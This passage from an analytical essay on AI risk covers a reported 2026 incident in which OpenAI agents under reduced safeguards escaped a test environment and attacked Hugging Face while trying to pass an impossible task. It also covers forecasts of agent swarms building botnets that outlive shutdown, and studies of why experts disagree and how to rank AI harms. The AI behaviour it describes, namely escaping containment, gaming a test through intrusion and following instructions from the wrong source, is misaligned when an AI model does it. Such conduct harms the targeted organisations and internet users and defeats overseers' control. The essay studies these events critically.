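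OpenAI's statement that its public safeguards would have detected the attack is reassuring for customers, but less so about the company's own laboratory, where an unreleased model accounted for nearly all the agents involved. Companies run their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer restrictions than the public versions have, so a serious loss of control, if one ever happens, may well begin there. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the July models were "operating under reduced safeguards".

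Another objection is that the systems were contained, which is true only in the practical sense that the damage stayed small and ended quickly. They did escape an environment designed to hold them. Luck partly explains why the damage was limited, since the investigators do not think the agents' runs ended on 12 July because their budgets had run out, and no one has shown that OpenAI ended them because it had noticed the attack.

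The test conditions are therefore a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from an ordinary customer's AI agent, but a much weaker reason not to expect it from the agents that companies run in their own research.

### Amodei's botnet forecast

Amodei forecasts that a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet by September 2027 at the latest. His scenario differs from the July attack only in that the agents are more capable, while being no better aligned. On Apollo's scale this would probably be a bounded loss of control, because people could eventually clean or replace the machines, though at enormous cost. The forecast is easier to defend than a prediction of extinction because it does not require the fourth premise of the argument for catastrophe.

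It does make several other assumptions. The most demanding is that AI will make a large jump in capability, from breaking into one company with the help of exposed passwords to holding millions of machines of many kinds while their owners try to get them back. Amodei expects this jump because AI is now speeding up its own development. If that acceleration slows, his dates will be too early.

He also assumes that alignment will improve little in the meantime, although the July attack gave every company a strong reason to work on it. This part of the forecast is as much a warning as a prediction, and it will have been useful if it leads companies to fix the problem and so prevent the disaster.

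The swarm would also need a motive. The July agents were trying to pass a test. Amodei describes them as a "fanatically devoted collective" attacking targets unrelated to their task. Some did sacrifice their own chances of passing to run experiments for the group, but others bargained, delayed or argued, and the attack was connected to the task as the agents understood it. They might have no use for the whole internet. But a botnet provides computing power and access, which many of them were looking for, and a swarm that built one only to raise its score would do as much damage as one that sought power for its own sake.

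A botnet could persist after the developer had shut down the agents that created it. The agents would have spread ordinary malicious software, which can run without a copy of the AI model on every hijacked machine. Ending the agents' runs largely ended the July attack, but it would not be enough to stop such a botnet.

Huang and Zuckerberg dismiss fears of AI catastrophe only in general terms. LeCun challenges those fears more directly by arguing that new attacks meet new defences. Companies can use AI to find and repair their own weaknesses before an attacker does, and they know their systems better than an intruder. But an attacker needs only some machines to be badly protected, and many internet devices belong to people who never update them. In July, Hugging Face removed the intruders within days, while OpenAI took longer to realise that they were its own agents. This is some evidence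 that a capable technology company can defend itself, as LeCun's view implies, but it is little evidence about everyone else.

Amodei's forecast is hard to disprove because he says that a swarm "could be capable" of a takeover, which could be true even if September 2027 passed without one. A fair test would have to measure the two things his forecast depends on, the agents' capability and their alignment. To test capability, evaluators could put the best agents of 2027, without their usual safeguards, into a large simulated network with active defenders. If the agents could not spread widely and survive repeated attempts to remove them, Amodei would have been wrong about how fast their abilities would grow. To test alignment, evaluators could give new models the same kind of impossible task that led to the July attack, along with an apparent way out of the test. If nearly all of them reported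 that the task was impossible and did not take the way out, he would have been wrong to assume that misalignment would stay at a similar level. The evaluators he wants to admit to every company would be well placed to run both tests, but the results would be reliable only if the models did not recognise them as tests.

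## Whether the two sides disagree about facts, forecasts or values

Two people can accept the same account of the July attack on Hugging Face and draw opposite conclusions. One expects engineers to fix what went wrong, while the other expects more capable agents to find ways around the fixes. Another investigation of the attack would not settle the argument, because they disagree about the future and about why AI systems behave as they do.

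### Five kinds of premise

Koçak and colleagues sort premises, the statements that lead to a conclusion, into five kinds, and people can disagree about any of them.

| Kind of premise | Example | What could settle a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Working out a woman's illness from her public posts is a privacy violation | Agreeing on a term, or using different words for different things |
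| Current fact | About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face | Records and measurements |
| Forecast | A swarm of agents could take over the internet by September 2027 | Time, or earlier signs that both sides accept in advance |
| Cause | Talking with a chatbot changes how people vote | Experiments |
| Value | Preventing extinction matters more than reducing discrimination | Persuasion, bargaining or a vote |

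Most arguments combine facts, forecasts and values. Someone who wants to ban political deepfakes because she thinks they will decide the next election is forecasting that many voters will see them, assuming as a matter of fact that fake videos change votes, and judging that the ban is worth the loss of free speech. Another study of voters will not change the mind of an opponent who rejects only the judgement about free speech.

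The right-hand column also depends on people being able to get the evidence. Disagreements about current facts should be the easiest to settle, but an AI company often holds the records and has no duty to publish them.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak and colleagues analysed nearly all of the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026, to find out which kinds of premise divide people in practice. The podcast's guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives.

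Language models did most of the analysis, starting with a summary of what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, then separately listed the guest's conclusions and the premises behind each one. A third, GPT-4.1, compared the two lists with the summary and wrote the final version. The models also added premises that a guest's argument needed but the guest had not stated. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one of these. Guests left values unstated most often, in 42.5% of cases, presumably because they thought them too obvious to mention.

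The researchers ended up with 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 were about existential risk. They classed 106 of these as pessimistic, 87 as optimistic and 16 as neutral. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which produced 9,182 pairs, and used the models to assess whether one person could hold both. In 82% of the pairs, the models' assessment was that one person could not. For those pairs, the researchers used the models to identify the conflicting premises and separate the root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were resolved.

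| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definition | 4.0% | 5.5% |

Guests talk about current facts more than anything else, so the roots of disagreements have to be compared with all premises. If every premise were equally likely to cause a disagreement, facts would account for 38.6% of the roots, but they account for only half that. Forecasts account for more than twice the share expected on the same basis. The difference for definitions is small enough to be due to chance.

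Optimists and pessimists also disagreed about cause and effect. The most common pessimistic account, given by 12 speakers, was that a very capable system with the wrong goals would displace humanity. Ten optimists answered that nobody can yet see a path to such a system, and five made LeCun's argument that AI has no evolved drive to dominate. Koçak and colleagues describe the underlying question as whether AI's makers design it, and can therefore control it, or whether its abilities emerge in ways they cannot foresee.

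The same method produced different patterns for two other subjects. On jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts, mainly whether new work will replace the old as it has in the past. On AI companions, values and definitions seemed to matter more, although there were too few conclusions to be sure. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, said that talking to an AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not challenge her evidence, but he thinks that contact with real people is better.

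To check the models' work, two doctoral students themselves extracted the arguments from 30 of the summaries. They then accepted 196 of the models' 200 chains of reasoning without reservation, which suggests that the extraction was reliable. But the students did not check how the models later matched and labelled thousands of disagreements, and the percentages in the table also depend on that step.

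### LeCun and Yampolskiy

One of the pairs is LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%. LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. On the podcast, LeCun concluded that people exaggerate AI's catastrophic risks and that developers can manage them step by step. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control over a superintelligent system.

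In the models' analysis, the two arguments conflict in seven places, and these conflicts have three causes. One is differing forecasts of how AI will develop. LeCun expects gradual progress, with time to add safeguards at each stage. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving, eventually rewrite their own code, and come into contact with people who want to misuse them.

The two sides also disagree about whether well-behaved AI systems could stop any that go rogue. LeCun says they could, because many groups will build AI at the same time. Yampolskiy replies that this works only for mistakes that people survive, because humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe the way a company can recover from a computer break-in.

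The models labelled the remaining root a disagreement about fact. LeCun argues from the long record of new defences being developed against new attacks, and Yampolskiy denies that this record applies to a disaster that would end human history. The two men may well agree about the past but disagree about whether it is a good guide to something new, which is closer to a disagreement about forecasts. If the models labelled many disagreements this way, even the 19% in the table overstates how much people argue about facts.

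The other four conflicts follow from the forecast. LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining it for decades without a general theory of safety. Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more. If they expected the same kind of progress, they could probably agree on which comparison fits.

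LeCun and Yampolskiy may disagree about values, although Koçak and colleagues conclude that they do not, because both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun could be right that the risk is manageable even if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can guarantee safety, as with aircraft. Their conclusions conflict only if one of them also believes that a technology this dangerous needs a guarantee. How small a chance of extinction people should accept is a question of value, and two people who both find extinction unacceptable can answer it differently.

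### What the podcast study leaves out

Fridman chooses his guests, who may not represent everyone in the debate and may not share all their real reasons. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to describe the reasons people give. The recordings end in March 2026, before the July attack, so the study cannot show whether the summer's incidents changed anyone's argument. It also does not analyse privacy or misinformation separately.

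A more serious limit for the dispute over priorities is that the method compares people who take opposite views of the same risk, and the models had instructions to ignore differences of emphasis. Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher, argued on the podcast that talk of controlling human-level AI distracts from immediate problems such as job losses. The models paired this with the economist Paul Krugman's view that automation is no different in kind from earlier changes, and found no conflicting premises, because Ng was arguing about what deserves attention. Gebru makes a similar complaint about the company leaders. The study therefore explains disagreement about whether AI could kill everyone much better than disagreement about whether to deal with that risk first.

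Some disagreements also fit the five kinds badly. The investor Marc Andreessen told Fridman that claims about AI destroying humanity cannot be tested and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. People who answer him are arguing about who bears the burden of proof. The researchers count such disputes as disagreements about values but admit that their scheme has no proper place for them.

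### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking. Everyone in the worried group was a specialist, as were two of the sceptics. The other nine sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

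| | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 31 hours | 80 hours |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
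| Chance of very severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Many participants who changed their estimates said that the arguments were not the reason. Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups still disagreed because people had not tried hard enough or had misunderstood each other. Each group could summarise the other's case well.

Different expectations for the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to shrink the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair by only about 1.2 points. Most forecasts about the economy and progress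 in AI's abilities were even less useful.

The groups differed much more about the long run. They expected very capable AI at about the same time, as the table shows, but disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop deadly goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as people did with many large mammals. Both observations are true, so the groups again disagree about which part of the past is relevant.

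The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted evidence of AI doing something dangerous in the real world. Similarly, pessimistic conclusions on the podcast had slightly more premises behind them. The difference may come from what each side has to argue rather than from temperament. One reader of the institute's summary pointed out that people who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, whereas their opponents can say that it never has. Another reader answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the worried group's argument is weakened by its failure to convince people chosen for their good predictions.

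The superforecasters' record on AI is weaker than this reply suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy* compared forecasts from an earlier tournament with what had happened by mid-2025. Across 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both underestimated AI's progress. That is a reason not to defer to either group, though accuracy about 2025 is weak evidence of accuracy about extinction by 2100.

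The July attack was partly the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for, though the agents did not copy themselves elsewhere. Rosenberg and colleagues finished three years earlier, so nobody can tell from their results whether the attack would have changed the sceptics' minds. It might have led them to expect more incidents without making them think extinction much more likely.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields often don't change people's minds much either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. The eight-week project was small, and staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, helped choose the worried group. But it supports the podcast study on the main point, because participants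 had time to discover differences in values and their forecasts still divided them more.

### What surveys of AI researchers show

The most frequently quoted figure in this debate comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The group invited people who had published at leading conferences and in journals, and about 15% replied. In one question, it asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer among the 1,321 people who received this version of the question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

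The survey question set no deadline, and it combined extinction with a permanent loss of power that people might survive. The 5% figure is therefore not the typical researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction soon, and it cannot confirm or refute Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. AI Impacts also asked about similar outcomes in other words. Its *FAQ* on methods reports that the median was 5% on every version except one, where it was 10%. The group takes this as a sign that the result is robust.

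Other answers in the same survey depended heavily on wording. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be much closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns about such effects and adds that surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about what AI can achieve.

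Forecasts also vary with who is asked. At a public event about AI risk at Harvard University, audience members answered an adapted version of the extinction question before the talk. Their mean answer was 50.5%, three times the AI researchers' mean. Much of the difference is probably because they had chosen to attend an event on the subject, though the question's wording and the date also differed.

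Some respondents objected to the extinction question. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the question did not say how AI would kill anyone. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he called such ideas a smokescreen that hides "mundane but much more urgent issues". Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether researchers worry about extinction, and that at least one survey should ask.

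More than half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey thought that two nearer harms from AI, misinformation and authoritarian control (including surveillance), deserved substantial or extreme concern. Between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. These percentages can't be used to rank the concerns, since the same person can be very concerned about misinformation because it is already happening and about extinction because it would be so much worse.

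A survey that lets people name their own worries can give a different impression. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them, and that the answers suggested little concern about an existential threat. This does not necessarily conflict with the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher who puts the chance at 5% when asked may not think to mention it otherwise. Company leaders who quote AI Impacts and critics who quote the London survey may therefore both be describing the same researchers correctly.

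Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that those who knew least about the ideas used in AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning more might make them more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject, and a survey taken at one moment cannot separate the two explanations. Knowledge alone does not produce agreement, since Thorstad knows the literature well and remains unconvinced.

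Forecasters' estimates differ less when the harm is less extreme. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median estimate of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. Superforecasters gave the higher estimate even though they made up most of the sceptics in 2023. People who accept these estimates could still disagree about whether governments should act on them.

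### Two research communities

Academic research on AI's harms has two main communities, which roughly match two of the groups in the public dispute. AI ethics researchers mostly study discrimination, accountability and other problems with systems in use, while AI safety researchers mostly study how to make capable systems reliable and keep them under control. The two communities also define alignment differently. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice, which includes asking whose values a system should follow.

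Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, selected from more than 100,000 published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. The communities could therefore lose many of these connections if a few people changed jobs.

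The same data also contain signs of overlap between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by counting keywords from each field, and by that measure 51% of the researchers with at least two papers had a mixed record. The test is crude, since a safety paper that mentions fairness once would count as mixed.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined how 3,555 papers on AI safety or AI ethics treat the other field. A language model scored each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. By these scores, 95.4% of the papers did not engage with the other field. Of the remaining 163, 72 presented both fields' concerns without discussing their differences, 59 tried to connect them and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety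 papers to attack the other field, for example by arguing that fears about loss of control assume abilities that real systems often lack.

The 95.4% does not show hostility, because the scores cannot distinguish a refusal to engage from a difference in subject. A paper about bias in lending, for example, has no particular reason to discuss rogue agents. The scoring was also difficult. When the researchers scored a sample themselves, they agreed with the model only moderately at first. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

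Still, the study shows that almost all the papers on collecting data without consent come from AI ethics, and almost all those on recursive self-improvement come from AI safety. Both fields work on protecting private data and preventing the misuse of AI, including deepfakes. So the two communities share more problems than their public quarrels suggest, but they rarely read each other's work on them.

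Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) that splitting people into ethics and safety camps misrepresents what they think and encourages them to treat each other as enemies. The public dispute supports this, since people like Marcus fit more than one of its four groups. People's doubts about AI causing human extinction are almost no guide to whether they think privacy matters.

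### How the three harms differ

What follows is an inference from the arguments in the earlier sections, not a finding of the podcast study.

The disagreement about privacy seems to be mostly about definitions and values. Meta and its critics can agree that the company uses what people say to its assistant to choose advertisements, and still disagree about whether people who keep using the assistant have consented. The podcast's debate about AI companions is the most similar case, because there too one side accepts the other's evidence but denies that it settles the matter. Better data would help establish how many people are harmed, but it would not settle whether inferring things about people from their public posts violates their privacy, or how much exposure is worth accepting for a given convenience. Legislatures and courts will have to decide those questions.

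Arguments about misinformation are more about cause and effect. The main dispute is over how much risk AI adds, and in particular whether false content made with AI changes beliefs and votes. Researchers can test this, and the persuasion experiments have already answered part of it. The rest depends on a forecast of how many voters persuasive chatbots will reach. More research should narrow this dispute faster than those over privacy and loss of control.

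The two sides disagree about loss of control mainly because their forecasts differ, along with their beliefs about what causes AI systems to adopt unintended goals. Within weeks, investigators established most of what happened in July, but the argument continued because people expect different things from the next generation of agents. Tests of capability and alignment that outside evaluators could run in 2027 would help with forecasts of the near future. They would probably help less with estimates about 2100, as the adversarial collaboration found when it looked for early signs.

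Values affect what people decide to do about a forecast. Two officials who both put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% may disagree about whether to slow down the industry to reduce that risk, or whether to put the same effort into helping people whose private data is already for sale.

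## How to rank harms that differ in size and certainty

A government that can pay for only one new programme has to compare a small chance of an enormous loss with a smaller loss that is already happening. Insurers routinely handle a similar problem by multiplying the size of each possible loss by its probability. The main argument for putting extinction first uses the same method, and many of the objections concern some part of that calculation.

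### The argument from expected loss

The expected loss from a risk is its probability multiplied by its size. If there is a 0.1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, the expected loss is 8 million deaths:

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

If the chance that everyone dies is one in a million, the expected loss in a population of 8 billion is 8,000 deaths. Expected losses let us compare risks of different sizes on one scale. An expected loss is not a forecast of the death toll, since in this example either everyone dies or nobody does.

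A large expected loss is not enough to justify spending money, because the money may achieve nothing. An official also needs to know how much of the risk a policy would remove and what it would cost:

value for money = (probability × size of loss × share of the risk removed) ÷ cost

Suppose, using invented numbers, that bad medical advice from chatbots is certain to kill 10,000 people, and that stricter testing would save 5,000 of them. The government could instead spend the same money on a programme that makes extinction less likely. The table gives the expected number of lives that programme would save, for comparison with the 5,000.

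| Chance of extinction | Programme removes 10% of the risk | Removes 1% | Removes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 million | 8 million | 80,000 |
| 0.1% | 800,000 | 80,000 | 800 |
| One in a million | 800 | 80 | 0.8 |

If the chance of extinction is 0.1%, the programme to reduce extinction risk does better as long as it removes more than 0.0625% of that risk. If the chance is one in a million, it would have to remove more than 62.5% of the risk to do better.

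The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%, close to the middle row. By this arithmetic, even they should put extinction first, unless they think that no affordable policy would reduce the risk much. That view is reasonable, because nobody has measured how much a pause or a safety test would achieve. A policy could also increase the risk, for example by handing the lead to a less careful developer. An increase from 0.1% to 0.101% would add 80,000 expected deaths.

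Privacy violations and misinformation rarely kill anyone, so comparing them with extinction means judging, without a calculation to settle it, how many people with faked nude pictures in circulation count for as much as one death. Less extreme kinds of loss of control are easier to compare because their damage can be estimated in dollars. Amodei fears that a botnet could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A 5% chance of losing $200 billion is an expected loss of $10 billion, which officials could compare with the yearly cost of fraud.

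### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody knows which row of such a table to use, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as a car insurer does, or by reasoning from a reliable model. Scientists can do both for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know enough physics to extrapolate to large ones. Extinction caused by AI has no precedent and no such model, so Narayanan and Kapoor call the forecasts of it "feelings dressed up as numbers".

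In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low estimate of the risk, but that estimate would describe today's systems and not the future ones people worry about.

A forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that their estimates of very unlikely events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one of whom always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Their scores would be almost identical because they differ only on events that hardly ever happen. To have a 95% chance of seeing the better forecaster ahead, you would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. Success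 at predicting elections therefore can't show whether a forecaster's 0.1% should be one in a million.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the decision. In the example above, a programme that removes 1% of the risk does better than medical testing if the chance of extinction is more than one in 16,000. An official unsure whether the chance is 0.1% or 10% would fund that programme either way, because both figures are above the threshold. But the better choice is unclear if the official doesn't know whether the chance is one in a million or 1%, and experts' estimates cover most of that range.

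Averaging the estimates hides how far apart they are. Someone who gives equal weight to 10% and one in a million gets an average of about 5%, even though they give a 50% weight to the risk being negligible. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. The average is still the right number to use when adding up expected losses, but it doesn't show how valuable it would be to find out which estimate is closer to the truth.

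A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defended the use of probabilities in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. The essay argues that calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, but a vaguer one that readers interpret differently. It also cites the site's forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which put the chance at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. This example is a weak reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that forecasting works for geopolitics, where there are earlier cases to learn from. The essay is more convincing when it argues that forecasters should name events that would change their estimates, such as a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for a day. The 2023 collaboration looked for such events and found few that would have changed estimates for 2100 much.

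One reader of the original essay replied that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know that. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit other people's freedom, because a government owes its citizens reasons they can accept. This is a strong argument against banning open models on the basis of a guess, but a weaker one against measures that restrict people less, such as making companies report incidents.

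### Tiny chances of vast losses

The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that people should believe in God because even a slight chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything they give up in this life. Narayanan and Kapoor think that some arguments about extinction work the same way, especially those that include everyone who might ever be born. If there will be a thousand future people for each person alive today, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction becomes an expected loss of 8 million lives instead of 8,000. A programme that removed only 1% of that risk would then save 80,000 expected lives, more than the medical testing, and with enough future people, extinction would rank first in every such comparison.

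Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, criticise longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today. They object that no harm confined to the present can ever rank first when harms are compared this way. The bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, add that people who never exist are not wronged by never existing. Thorstad concludes from his critique of the power-seeking argument that if AI is less likely to end humanity than longtermists believe, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes.

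These objections don't affect much of the table, because it counts only people alive now and its upper rows don't depend on tiny probabilities. People have good reason to insure their houses against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening in any year, and that reason doesn't rely on Pascal's argument.

An old objection to Pascal's wager also applies to minute probabilities of harm. There might be a god who punishes people for believing in the wrong one, and the two remote possibilities cancel each other out. Similarly, a pause in AI development might prevent extinction, or it might delay the invention that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. Jecker and colleagues want any ranking to include other threats to humanity, along with the ways AI might reduce them. When the chances are one in a billion, the ranking depends mostly on which scenarios someone remembered to include. A government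 could ignore every risk below some cut-off, but it would then also ignore a thousand separate risks that each fell just below it, even if at least one of them was quite likely to happen.

### Who bears the harm and who agreed to it

Adding up lives ignores whose lives they are. Suppose that reading everyone's private messages would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, because the police would catch a few people planning to misuse AI. This would save 8,000 expected lives, and a government that only added up losses might do it. Loi and colleagues argue that no benefit elsewhere, however large, can cancel out human dignity and basic rights. Jecker and colleagues object on grounds of justice that reasoning aimed only at the greatest total good can excuse sacrificing people who are already disadvantaged. The technology executives and philosophers who promote this reasoning are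 rarely disadvantaged themselves.

But the people who would die in a catastrophe did not agree to the risk either. A farmer in a country with no AI industry bears the same risk of extinction as an engineer in San Francisco, but receives far less of the profit and has no vote on American law. The objection about consent therefore supports limits on companies that impose a risk on everyone else, even though it also counts against invading people's privacy to protect humanity. Coxon makes this kind of argument in accusing the companies of gambling with other people's lives.

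### Evidence, tractability and irreversibility

People who reject expected loss, or do not trust the numbers, have other reasons for ranking one harm above another. The table shows how five of these reasons apply to the three harms.

| Reason for priority | Privacy violations | Misinformation | Severe loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in hand | Strong | Strong that it occurs, weak on how much AI adds | Weak, apart from smaller incidents |
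| Known remedies | Collect less data and limit access to it | Partial, since anyone can run an open model | Security and testing help, but nobody has a full solution |
| Justice to people harmed now | Strong | Strong for victims of fakes and fraud | Little, because the harm lies in the future |
| Irreversibility | Often permanent for the person exposed | Measured effects on opinion mostly fade | Permanent for everyone |
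| Cost of waiting for proof | Harm continues at a known rate | Uncertain | Potentially total |

Thorstad thinks the unprecedented concern about extinction calls for an equally strong argument. Someone who reasons by expected loss can answer that even a weak argument justifies some action if the loss is large enough. But evidence also helps officials see whether a policy works. A regulator who orders a social network to stop its chatbot from undressing people in images can count those images a month later, while one who tries to lower the risk of extinction from 2% to 1% would have no comparable way to check the result.

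The irreversibility of extinction favours acting early to prevent it, since people can later repeal a mistaken rule. But delaying AI can also do irreversible harm if it delays medical advances. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

The *International AI Safety Report* calls the problem of timing an "evidence dilemma". Officials who act on thin evidence may impose useless rules, while those who wait may act too late. The speed of the technology determines which mistake is worse. Waiting is sensible if a clear warning will come ten years before a disaster, but if it comes only 12 months before and a law takes 24 months to pass and enforce, the law will be a year late.

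Amodei's proposals show how quickly the balance can change. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so Anthropic concluded that the law should only require companies to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. By June 2026 he wanted mandatory outside tests for four dangers, none of them privacy or misinformation, and he wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but he thought stricter measures would be premature. Three months later, after the attack on Hugging Face, he called on the whole industry to slow down.

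The dilemma alone is not enough to rank harms, since anyone can claim that proof of the danger that most concerns them will arrive too late. Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments do not worry much about alien invasions. Early action is easier to justify for loss of control than for alien invasions, because the July attack provided real, though limited, evidence for parts of the argument.

### When one harm makes another worse

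The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks it is a mistake to treat the harms as separate, as all these comparisons do. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls a risk "decisive" if a superintelligent system could end humanity's prospects in one abrupt event. A risk is "accumulative" if smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

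She illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, and order is hard to restore because years of disinformation have deepened divisions. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

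The weakest step is the last one, from collapse to permanent collapse. To the objection that earlier civilisations fell without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 demonstrated. But societies recovered from the pandemic, and the connections that spread the virus also helped distribute vaccines. Her scenario also requires many things to go wrong together, and the complaint about unreliable probabilities applies to it as much as to a sudden takeover. She leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and says that researchers still need to test the idea with simulations.

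A more modest version of the argument is easier to defend. Loi and colleagues suggest that human rights violations can erode democracy, which makes it harder for countries to cooperate against existential threats. Surveillance could frighten the journalists and employees who expose dangerous practices, and manipulation could turn voters against sensible rules. Loi and colleagues consider this path about as plausible as catastrophe from misaligned AI, though they say that part of their argument needs more empirical research.

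Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a small test of whether opponents in a bitter conflict over surveillance can still cooperate on safety. Four days after an appeals court upheld the company's designation as a supply-chain risk, Amodei signed the voluntary safety standards at the White House. The two sides cooperated to that extent, but voluntary standards require little of either.

The technical connection between the harms is stronger. The agent that handed its owner's emails to a stranger and the agents that attacked Hugging Face may both have followed instructions from the wrong source. Limiting what the agents could access would have reduced the damage in both cases. Officials who fund privacy and control separately might undervalue a rule limiting access in both budgets, because they would count only one of its benefits in each. They would count both if they compared policies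 instead of harms.

Protecting privacy sometimes conflicts with keeping control of AI. To catch a dangerous AI agent, a company has to keep records of what the agent did, including the private emails it read. A government afraid of AI-made biological weapons might want to scan everyone's conversations with chatbots. Even if the harms are linked, officials then have to decide how much privacy to give up for how much control.

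### Resilience or slowing down

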